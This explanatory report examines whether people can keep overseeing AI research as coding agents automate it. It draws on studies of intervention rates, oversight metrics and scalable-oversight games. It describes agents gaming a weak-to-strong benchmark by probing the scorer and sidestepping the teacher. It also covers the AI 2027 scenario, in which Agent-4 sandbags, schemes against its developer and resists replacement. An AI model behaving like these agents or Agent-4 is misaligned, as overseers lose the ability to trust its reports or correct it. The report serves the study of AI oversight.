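It would also help to know what determines the number 50. If it reflects how many serious cases there are, it should rise as agents do more work. If it reflects how many cases the staff have time to read, human review happens at a fixed rate, like the monthly review in the earlier example. Doubling the number of agents would then halve the share of their work that people see, without anyone deciding to check less.

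Neither monitor reviews a model generation as a whole. The online monitor checks single actions before they run, so a model could pass it a billion times while a flaw in its training still affected its successor.

### Fewer interventions per session

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) provides more direct evidence of how people supervise agents. From August to December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

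People could be intervening less because Claude's work has improved or because they are paying less attention. Suppose Claude used to make ten mistakes per session and people corrected 54 percent of them. If it now makes five, they correct 66 percent, and oversight has improved. If it still makes ten, they correct only 33 percent. The doubled success rate is evidence that Claude's work has improved, but nobody can settle the question without counting the mistakes that people missed. The figures also stop in December 2025, before Claude led even 1 percent of Anthropic's research and development.

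The same study looked at how users of Claude Code in general change as they gain experience:

| Way of supervising | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action automatically | about 20% of sessions | over 40% of sessions |
| Interrupt Claude while it works | 5% of turns | about 9% of turns |

A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the table as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching for trouble and stepping in when necessary. On this view, people haven't given up oversight, because they can oversee Claude well without approving everything, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

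That is plausible, and most people manage experienced colleagues similarly. But an interruption isn't always a sign of careful monitoring. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only 32 percent of interruptions. Another 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had the help they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. The Decoder is more sceptical than Anthropic and emphasises that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

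Longer turns would weaken Anthropic's case further. If people interrupt 5 percent of one-minute turns, they interrupt five times in every 100 minutes of work. If they interrupt 9 percent of two-minute turns, they interrupt only 4.5 times in every 100 minutes. The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds during the study, but the longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

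People also seem to be less involved where the work is harder. Among customers who connect their own software to Claude, 87 percent of the simplest actions had some form of human involvement, compared with 67 percent of the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. In Claude Code, Claude partly compensates by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help when Claude detects that it is unsure, but they don't prevent mistakes it makes confidently.

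The evidence fits a move from checking each step to watching for trouble better than it fits a simple loss of oversight. But watching only works if people recognise trouble in time, and a person running 16 agents can't watch them all. The change is also hard to reverse, because someone who went back to approving every action would lose most of the speed that made the agents useful.

### Who can stop the work

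The companies have published least about the veto. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI says that people set priorities, assess results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system. It also paused some reinforcement-learning work after a security incident in July 2026, so its people could still halt at least part of the process. Anthropic recorded no AL5 work, which means that people had some part in every kind of task it measured.

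These records don't show how often people reject a model that is ready for release, or on what evidence. Even a count of rejections would be hard to interpret, because a board that approves all 20 models it reviews might have examined 20 good models or might approve anything.

Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators with access comparable to its own risk assessors'. They are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures like the ones above. This would add valuable reviewers whose jobs don't depend on the next release, but verifying and reporting would not by themselves give them the power to stop a model.

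### The oversight gap

A fall in human checking matters only if too little remains. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as the extent to which people understand the research process and exercise informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight AI development needs and how much it gets. The paper distinguishes both from oversight capacity, which is how much oversight an organisation could achieve with its expertise, staff and tools. A company can have the capacity but not use it, for example because of the cost.

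Automation can narrow the gap because AI agents leave detailed logs, can be monitored constantly in ways human employees wouldn't accept, and may come to make fewer errors than people. If agents take over routine work, researchers also have more time to check it. But automation can also widen the gap, because agents produce more work to check, each decision matters more when progress is fast, and researchers may lose their expertise.

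Both companies show signs of that last problem. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore." At OpenAI, agents have taken over so much troubleshooting that one team closed its human-staffed support sessions, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work Hours Everyday Than Human Researchers*. Those sessions were probably inefficient, but they showed people what was going wrong in each other's work.

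Human effort isn't growing nearly as fast as the agent work it would have to cover. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment rose 77 percent from January to September, while agent work per researcher rose elevenfold from May to October. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since much safety research doesn't involve supervising agents. Still, better tools would have to make up most of the difference.

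Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects. The following ones would help to show whether the gap is widening:

| Metric | Sign of a widening gap | Related company figure |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in AI-made work, by kind of review | More defects, or longer before anyone finds them | Automated review would have caught a third of past incident bugs |
| Planted sabotage that oversight systems catch | They catch a smaller share | One in 47,000 decisions blocked, with no count of misses |
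| Researchers' time spent on review | Falls while AI produces more | Interventions per session down from 5.4 to 3.3 |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Grows without closer checking | People still credited with most main ideas at OpenAI |
| Actions AI may take without approval | The list gets longer | No work at AL5 at Anthropic |

Chan and colleagues also want companies to record real attempts by AI to subvert research. More attempts would mean the work needs more oversight, even if the company caught every one. The researchers consider the metrics most useful in combination. For example, if AI were playing a larger part in important decisions, that would be more worrying if defects were also rising.

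The first metric in the table measures the gap most directly but takes the most effort to collect. A company would have to record which work AI produced, who reviewed it and how, and what turned out to be wrong with it. Lists of permitted actions, records of researchers' time and surveys about major decisions are easier to start with.

Chan and colleagues suggest reporting the proportion of AI outputs that have defects, but that proportion can fall while the number of defective outputs rises. Suppose a laboratory's AI writes 1,000 code changes a month. People read 500 of them closely, and 1 percent of those still have defects afterward. They skim the other 500, and 3 percent of those still have defects, for a total of 20 defective changes. A year later, the AI makes half as many mistakes per change but writes 8,000 changes a month, and people still have time to read only 500 closely. About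 115 defective changes now get through each month, nearly six times as many, although the defect rate has fallen from 2 percent to 1.4 percent.

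## Experiments on whether people can judge the work of faster or more capable systems

A reviewer could spend a week on one code change and still miss its fault if the system that wrote it understands the subject better. In the growth models, each review had a fixed chance of catching a fault, but that chance probably changes as the systems improve. Nobody seems to have measured this change directly by giving the same reviewers work from successive frontier models. Researchers have instead tested parts of the job, such as choosing what to try next, comparing research proposals and spotting deliberate sabotage.

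### Choosing the next experiment

In Anthropic's next-step test, described earlier, the best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time when the researcher had taken a detour, but only about 20 percent of the time when the researcher had chosen well. Much of that difference arises because Anthropic picked the moments by how well the researcher had chosen. Suppose a researcher and an AI each make the right choice 70 percent of the time, independently of each other. The AI will do better in 70 percent of the cases where the researcher was wrong, and worse in none of them, but it will never do better where the researcher was right. Neither sample would show that the two are equally good.

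The 64 percent figure therefore isn't evidence that the model has better judgment than the researchers. The rise from 51 percent for an earlier model is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments. The 20 percent figure is a useful check on the judge, which was also a Claude model. A judge that simply favoured Claude's suggestions would have favoured them in both samples.

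A newer test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), avoids the problem by scoring what the chosen experiments achieve. It set eight research problems in areas such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. A person or a model described each experiment in words, and the same coding agent ran it on a single chip, with up to 40 hours of computing per attempt. The standard for each problem was the best attempt by any of 24 human experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40.

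If people had to choose the experiments, research on problems like these would take more than twice as long on the same chips. This slowdown is also growing, because the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months, so the models have mostly improved by reaching good answers sooner.

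But Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results. Because they set the problems themselves, the test doesn't cover deciding which problem is worth solving. The experts also had no AI help in designing experiments, so the test doesn't show how a model compares with a researcher who uses one, as researchers in laboratories now do.

### Doing research towards a goal that people set

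Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents a problem that resembles human oversight of a more capable system. A weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a strong model has to learn from those labels. The question is how much of its ability the strong model can show with such a poor teacher. The measure is the performance gap recovered:

Gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

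The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 percent and the best possible score is 80, a student that scores 70 has recovered half of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and recovered 97 percent, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, because the agents worked a total of 800 hours, while two people working eight-hour days would have worked roughly 110. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them adapt their methods to the test.

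Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports results for the two best methods on new kinds of task. The better one recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding. The other recovered 75 percent in mathematics but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's real training system, and the score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They tried only one idea and suspect that they applied it too crudely, so the trial is weak evidence that such methods fail at full scale, but there is no evidence yet that they work at that scale.

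People still chose the problem, built the datasets and decided what counted as success. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. But the agents did worse when people prescribed a sequence of steps than when left to plan their own work.

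The people were most useful as reviewers, because the agents cheated. One agent ignored the teacher and picked the most common answer to a mathematics problem, because that answer was usually right. On coding tasks, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some changed a single answer, resubmitted and used the score to tell which version was correct. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

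Someone who looked only at the scores would have accepted this work. The researchers caught it because they could follow what the agents had done, and they say that understanding the agents' ideas took far less time than coming up with them would have. This is encouraging because human reviewers can keep up with faster workers as long as checking the work is much easier than doing it. But we can't tell from the cheats people caught how many they missed. Wen and colleagues also expect agents to produce hard-to-verify ideas if training rewards only results, and they suggest training agents to keep their work understandable.

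In a later study, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*, Claude improved benchmark results for all ten kinds of failure it worked on, without making the models less capable. People had again supplied the measure of success. If AI can pursue almost any goal that comes with a reliable score, human influence depends increasingly on judging work that has no reliable score.

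### Judging research that has no score

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers rated 135 proposals that Claude had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored, with strong confidence, at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

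The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues put other researchers' agreement at 77 percent, or 83 percent on the 50 pairs where they could compare two people's ratings directly. Each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. The other models' scores were indistinguishable from guessing, including those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general tests of AI agents.

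Some of the models' errors may be easy to fix. When both proposals answered the same question, the models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, though the sample was only 18 pairs. On 74 pairs that answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researcher 69 percent of the time.

The results for people are more worrying. Before any discussion, researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time. This doesn't mean they were guessing. If two reviewers judge independently and each picks the better proposal with probability q, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

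Agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 53 percent would then mean that each reviewer was right about 62 percent of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 percent on judgments in which one of them felt strongly confident, which would mean that each was right about 80 percent of the time. These estimates are too high if reviewers share mistaken beliefs, since they would then agree more often without being right.

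Even so, a veto based on a single quick reading isn't worth much. Baig and colleagues attribute 17 percent of the disagreements to one person misreading the proposal, which a conversation can correct. Another 23 percent came from different expectations about what would work and 21 percent from different views of what matters, and more careful reading wouldn't settle those. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. One reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. A laboratory deciding how to spend six months of computing power would presumably take longer and might do much better.

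Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model could also lose points for being right when the researchers were wrong. This may partly explain why models beat experts in *TasteVal* but trail them in *TASTE*. The simpler explanation is that models are better at research when they get quick feedback from experiments. If so, people would keep their advantage mainly in decisions where it is hardest to prove, and it would be difficult to convince a manager who wants to save time that people should keep making them.

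Good writing makes AI work even harder to judge. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI proposals with human research papers without knowing who had written which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Reviewers often treat clear writing as a sign of clear thinking, but it is a less reliable sign in AI proposals.

### Overseers weaker than the system they check

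To measure how oversight changes with the gap in ability, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play against each other. One played the overseer, and the other tried to defeat it. They rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

Overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

D is the opponent's lead in rating points. With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time, and when it is 400 points behind, it wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues then estimated how skill in each game depends on general ability, using ratings from a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. From this they calculated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability:

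| Game | The overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that another AI hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The debate result is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Success rates are even lower for larger gaps.

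Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to reviewing AI development, and the only one in which extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. A laboratory whose reviewers improved as fast as its models would still fall behind in a game like this. However, the more capable models were only more likely to write flaws that worked, not better at disguising them. The flaws were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people, so human reviewers might have done better than the table suggests.

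The figures already include the benefit of chains, in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Chains make each check easier but require every check to succeed. If ability helps both sides equally, the calculation is fairly simple:

Chance that the whole chain succeeds = [1 / (1 + 10^((g/n − a)/400))]^n

Here g is the total gap in general ability, n is the number of checks, and a is the overseer's lead in the game when both sides have equal general ability. The table applies the formula to a gap of 800 points:

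| Checks in the chain | Overseer leads by 800 points at equal ability | No lead at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 83% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 88% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 81% | almost 0% |

A chain of overseers, each checking a stronger AI than the last, can let a weak overseer supervise far stronger AIs than it could alone, if checking is much easier than deceiving. If it isn't, extra links only add chances to fail. People could be the first link, but they would then examine only the weakest AI and would have to trust every later check.

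Engels and colleagues also show how the risk of losing control accumulates over successive generations. If each generation brings an independent 1 percent chance that oversight fails permanently, the chance of still having control falls to one half after 69 generations. That takes 16 months if each generation takes a week, or ten weeks if each takes a day. At a 10 percent risk, the chance falls to one half within seven generations.

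No people played as overseers, and the models tried to deceive because they were told to play a role. Engels and colleagues tested only single checks and calculated the results for chains of them. A laboratory therefore can't use the percentages to judge how good its own reviewers are. The lesson is that the kind of check matters as much as the size of the gap, so laboratories should look for checks that give the reviewer an advantage from the start.

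### Losing the skill to review

People can also get worse at reviewing an AI's work because the AI is usually right. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed problems that an automated system had failed to report, or followed its faulty advice. Error rates were around 55 percent, even though the pilots had the information they needed to notice the mistakes. The pilots still knew how to fly but had stopped checking, and this failure of attention might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

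Accountability seems to make people more attentive. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. A laboratory may therefore get better reviews if it names one person as responsible for each approval than if it sends every change to a shared queue.

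The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. Before the centres introduced an AI that points out possible growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. Within months of the AI's introduction, the rate in colonoscopies they did without it had fallen by about a fifth, to 22.4 percent.

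The study compared 1,443 examinations from before and after the change without randomly assigning patients to the two periods, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop. The result is not evidence against AI-assisted examinations, and it doesn't show whether the skill would return with practice.

Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues describe, tested work closer to AI research. Developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI and some without. Those who used AI were worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding faults, and on average they weren't significantly faster. These developers failed to acquire a skill, whereas the doctors apparently lost one they already had.

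That difference matters for AI laboratories because a new training method may be unfamiliar to everybody, whereas a colon looks much the same from one year to the next. Regular practice without AI, which the World Economic Forum article recommends for reviewers, might preserve old skills, but it wouldn't teach staff about methods that only the AI has used. To stay competent, staff would have to keep doing some of the newest work themselves, which would slow the laboratory down.

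The habit of trusting a system that is usually right probably carries over to AI research, because it doesn't depend on the subject, but the size of the effect may differ. A researcher can stop and rerun an experiment, while a pilot has to act within seconds. But a second doctor can often establish whether the first one missed a growth, while a flaw in a model's aims may go unnoticed for generations of models. The automation in these studies made mistakes, but it wasn't trying to mislead anyone, so the results are weak evidence of how people would cope with a system that was.

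People appear to be reading less of the code that AI writes. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. Cleaner code could explain some of the decline, but it doesn't explain why staff at OpenAI describe reading less code. One researcher, Daniel Selsam, wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another, who goes by roon, said that staff had no real choice but to have one copy of the Astra model read another's output, and that people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier.

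### When the reviewer is also an AI

An AI assistant can help a person judge a more capable system. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), a second model, the warden, follows a conversation between a person and an AI that may be trying to manipulate them. Even an ordinary model significantly reduced how often the manipulation worked, although the warden can't see the AI's private reasoning. This suggests that the helper doesn't need to be the most capable model available, so a laboratory could use an older one it understands better.

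However, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that AI monitors are exposed to the same risks as the systems they monitor, and that finding a problem doesn't by itself prevent it. Whether people remain in the loop depends largely on how they divide the work with the monitor. Suppose a person catches 50 percent of faults and an AI reviewer independently catches 90 percent. Two arrangements are possible:

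| Arrangement | Faults caught if the AI reviewer works well | Faults caught if it catches only 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The person reads everything, and so does the AI | 95% | 55% |
| The person reads only what the AI flags | At most 90% | At most 10% |

While the AI reviewer works well, having a person read everything adds only about five percentage points, so a busy laboratory might reasonably stop doing it. But if the reviewer has a flaw that makes it miss the faults that matter, a person who reads everything still catches half of them, while a person who reads only what the AI flags sees almost none and has no obvious way to notice. That person still signs the approval but is relying on the AI's judgment. Anthropic's weekly selection of about 50 serious cases for people to read works in this second way, although it is only one of the company's checks.

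A laboratory could test how much people now rely on the AI reviewer by planting faults and instructing the AI to pass them. People's judgment would be adding something if they still caught some of the faults, but if they caught none, the human check would depend entirely on the AI.

Companies can't assume that their staff would oversee AI well. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes the objection that Google DeepMind asserted, without demonstrating it, that oversight of AI inside the company would work at least as well as oversight of human employees. DeepMind relied on this assumption to argue that its models couldn't cause severe harm by secretly working against the company. According to the objection, tired or hurried staff may ignore alerts, trust the system too readily or misunderstand what it can access.

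Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the staff responsible to explain it, including how it works, why they designed it that way and how it might fail. The staff could use AI to find and display files but not to produce answers, and they would have to show that they had understood the work when they approved it. If they failed, the laboratory would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had fixed the problem.

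This wouldn't require an audit of everything. If a fraction f of all contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is:

Chance of finding a failure = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one such contribution. If only 5 percent would fail, the laboratory needs 90 audits for the same chance. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding but poor at finding a single project that nobody understands, unless the auditors have some reason to look there.

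Under one large exception in the proposal, staff wouldn't have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour any better than the field as a whole can. They could therefore pass an audit by explaining exactly how they trained a model, even if they couldn't say why it behaves as it does.

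## Written scenarios and expert interviews on how human influence would fade

People have written scenarios of how human influence would fade and asked researchers what they expect, because nobody can run an experiment that follows a laboratory through dozens of AI generations to see when its staff lose influence. A scenario can show a coherent path, in which each step follows from the last for reasons that real managers might have. Neither scenarios nor interviews are evidence that a path will happen, since a plausible story can be false and experts can all make the same mistake.

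Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the best-known scenario, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he worked on it because plenty of people talked about an AI takeover, but few were "gaming out what that would actually look like".

Detail makes a scenario easier to criticise but less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has an 11 percent chance. The AI critic Gary Marcus makes a similar complaint in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, where he calls AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and says the future will almost certainly go differently. He is probably right about the exact story, but people could lose influence in many ways, so a low probability for one story doesn't make the outcome unlikely.

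### A committee that still votes

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought AI progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

In January 2027, each OpenBrain researcher manages a team of AI agents. The company updates its model, Agent-2, every day, so reviewers never have a finished version to examine. In March the agents find a way for the next model, Agent-3, to reason in long lists of numbers instead of words. The lists can carry more than 1,000 times as much information, but the staff can't read them and have to ask the model for a summary.

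In the scenario AI 2027, by April 2027 people need several days to double-check what the AI system Agent-3 does in one. By June, its developer, OpenBrain, makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month, and most of its staff can't usefully contribute. Researchers who suggest an idea often learn that the AI tested it three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. The best researchers still matter, since research would slow by half without people.

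In *AI 2027*, tests in September suggest that the newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company. When researchers add random noise to it, it gets better at some safety research, as if it had been holding back. The safety team wants to stop using it, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. In one ending, a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's aims. By mid-2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always give it.

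| Time in the story | What changes | Role people lose | Does anyone decide to give it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | AI takes over coding | Most of doing the work | Yes, to go faster |
| March to April | Reasoning becomes unreadable and output outruns checking | Much of reviewing | No, they choose a better model and lose review as a result |
| June | AI has already tested most of people's ideas | Much of choosing the direction | No |
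| September | Even Agent-3 struggles to follow Agent-4 | Most of what is left of reviewing | No |
| October to November | The committee keeps Agent-4 and later gives Agent-5 more autonomy | Part of the veto | Yes |
| 2028 | Approval becomes routine | The veto, in practice | No |

In *AI 2027*, the people at OpenBrain lose much of their ability to review the work before they lose their say over direction, and nobody ever takes away their formal authority. In a second ending, which starts from the same committee, people slow down and stay in control. So a human decision still matters months after most of the staff have stopped following the work.

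The March decision to give up readable reasoning may matter more than the October vote, though it looks like an ordinary technical improvement. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that if the AI systems were still reasoning in mostly faithful English by then, people would notice bad aims much more easily and the story would be more hopeful. The committee would have had more than circumstantial evidence to vote on. A laboratory that wants to keep a useful veto should therefore treat giving up readable reasoning as a decision about oversight and consult the people who hold the veto first.

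### From directing to verifying

Anthropic describes its possible futures in much less detail. Of the two mentioned earlier, it thinks the industry is probably heading for the one where people still set directions and judge results, rather than the one where they mainly verify what AI builds. Progress could also stall, which would give governments and societies the most time to adapt, but the company thinks this is unlikely.

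Even while people still judge results, their checks could become cursory. Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. With 10,000, each person would answer for the work of 100. Someone who spent a 40-hour week only on checking would have 24 minutes for each person-week of work. With 100,000, they would have 2.4 minutes.

People could also stop choosing the direction of research without ever deciding to stop. Anthropic says that working with capable models has already given its staff far more ideas than the company can pursue. A researcher who picks three projects from an AI's list of 200 still chooses the direction, at least among the options listed, but if the AI also ranks the list and the researcher always takes the top three, the AI is choosing the direction.

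Anthropic expects that once people mainly verify AI's work, the pace of development will be "determined entirely by the availability of compute" or by how fast AI finds efficiencies. That leaves no room for reviews that must finish before work continues, so the verifiers would often report on systems that AI had already replaced.

### Losing influence without a leap in capability

Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes people losing influence because AI is better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than goals that are not. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to train one to persuade people than to help them find out what is true. At first the measures work fairly well. Over time, the systems get better at improving the measured results in ways that people wouldn't want, and society becomes too complicated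 for people to understand or correct.

The same could happen inside an AI laboratory that judges each generation of models by how many safety problems its tests find. Methods that remove problems would lower the count, but so would methods that produce models whose problems the tests miss. After enough generations, the count might be close to zero, and people would have lost the ability to review the models without anyone deciding to give it up.

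The second half of Christiano's essay describes a more abrupt failure. Some systems might learn to seek influence because that helps them score well in training, and they would behave well as long as this served them. Then a war, a cyberattack or some other shock could make many automated systems fail together, at a point when people depended on them too much to recover. People can therefore lose control suddenly after their understanding has faded gradually.

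*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence without a sudden jump in AI capability or an AI that plots against anyone. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and participation. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people's needs. Losses in one area also make losses elsewhere more likely. For example, companies that earn most of their money from AI could spend some of it lobbying for rules that reduce people's influence further.

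This argument concerns whole societies, but it also applies to the people who build AI. Part of their influence comes from being able to refuse to work. In *AI 2027*, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off after intense protests from employees. Earlier in the story, OpenBrain sidelines or fires some staff, including people sympathetic to AI safety, and this hurts the company only somewhat because AI does so much of the work. A strike that would halve the pace of research one year might hardly affect it the next. The staff would then have lost a veto that no rule had granted or protected.

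### When alignment works and people still leave

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that people could lose influence even if AI systems do what their developers intend. In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Schulman, 2023), he expected AI to become better than people at practically every job. Companies run by AI could then be much faster than those run by people, because AI thinks and decides faster and is easier to manage. Owners would have a strong economic incentive to hand decisions over to AI, and the same might apply to armies and governments.

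In this story, people give up their roles deliberately, one at a time, and each choice may be sensible for the company making it. The pressure to hand over decisions depends on how much of the working time they take up. AI research requires constant small decisions about what to try next, so a laboratory has more to gain from handing them over than most businesses do.

Schulman notes that others have proposed slowing or pausing development and avoiding risky kinds of training, such as rewarding AI for success at very long tasks. He considers both remedies flawed and suggests a third, which he also calls deeply flawed. Under his proposal, developers would build AI systems to ask for human approval before any consequential action. The person would have to understand the action's reasons, benefits and drawbacks rather than simply press a button. The AI might have to teach them the background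 and even quiz them.

This rule, which Schulman calls a leash, would address the problem of people signing what they don't understand. It would also take a lot of human time. If each approval took half an hour, 100 full-time approvers could handle 8,000 a week. Anthropic's 30,000 agents do about five million hours of work in that time, so there would be one approval for every 625 hours of agent work. That might be enough if the rule covered only major decisions, such as whether to start training a successor.

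Schulman expects strong pressure to drop the leash because it slows things down. He thinks a more serious flaw is that regulators would use it to protect jobs, as he says happened with conductors on the New York subway. For AI development, a bigger problem may be that the AI enforces the rule on itself. A system with flawed aims might not recognise an action as consequential, and it would also be teaching the approver what to think about the action. A laboratory could reduce that problem by having someone else write the lesson and the quiz.

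*AI #197*, by thezvi, describes a debate in late 2026 over whether people should hand the future to AI if they build an aligned superintelligence. Many people said they were against it, but thezvi writes that "‘Handover is not the plan’ is not a plan." Many also realised how strong the pressure to hand over would be.

### How faults could pass from one generation to the next

A fault can spread even when every system is trying to follow its instructions. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 helps train and grade Agent-4, and tries to make it follow OpenBrain's written rules. But on most questions Agent-3 can't tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest, so it rewards both. Agent-4 becomes very good at looking honest, and its developers' tests don't reliably detect the difference either.

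Goals can also shift during training. Suppose a model learns to gather resources because this helps it to be useful. At first it works out each time whether gathering more would help. That reasoning takes computing time, so training gradually removes it, and the model ends up gathering resources whether or not they help anyone. Its idea of honesty could narrow in the same way, until a convenient half-truth no longer counts as a lie, though the model would still describe its rules in the same words if asked.

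Finally, a system could pass on its aims deliberately, as Agent-4 does. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors.

Anthropic also describes the opposite hope. AI systems might be aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people have missed, and wise enough to stop development if they can't. A simple equation covers both possibilities:

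Fault in the next generation = a × fault in this generation + d

Here d is the new fault that each generation adds, and a is how much of the old fault remains or how far it grows. If a is below 1, each system partly repairs what it inherited and the fault levels off. If a is above 1, the fault keeps growing. The table starts from no fault and sets d to 1:

| Value of a | After 5 generations | After 20 | After 50 |
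|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 57 | 1,164 |

After five generations, a laboratory would have to tell 4.1 from 6.1 to know whether its systems were on course to level off or get steadily worse. That would be hard, because nobody has a precise scale for measuring an AI's aims. Anthropic concedes that people may be unable to build tools that show which trend they are on. The value of *a* could also differ between faults. An AI that repairs nearly all the bugs it inherits might still make a flaw in its own goals worse.

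It would help to compare each model with a fixed standard instead of with its predecessor. If reviewers accept any model that keeps at least 98 percent of what they valued in the last one, half of what they originally valued could be gone after 35 generations, even though every model passed.

The hope that AI would refuse to build a successor is also hard to check. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 protects itself by holding back research that would lead to its replacement. A real system that refused might be showing good judgment or protecting itself, and people would have to work out which before deciding whether to overrule it.

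### What 25 researchers expected

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might speed up AI research, whether this could lead to an intelligence explosion, what companies would do with such systems, and which risks and rules mattered most.

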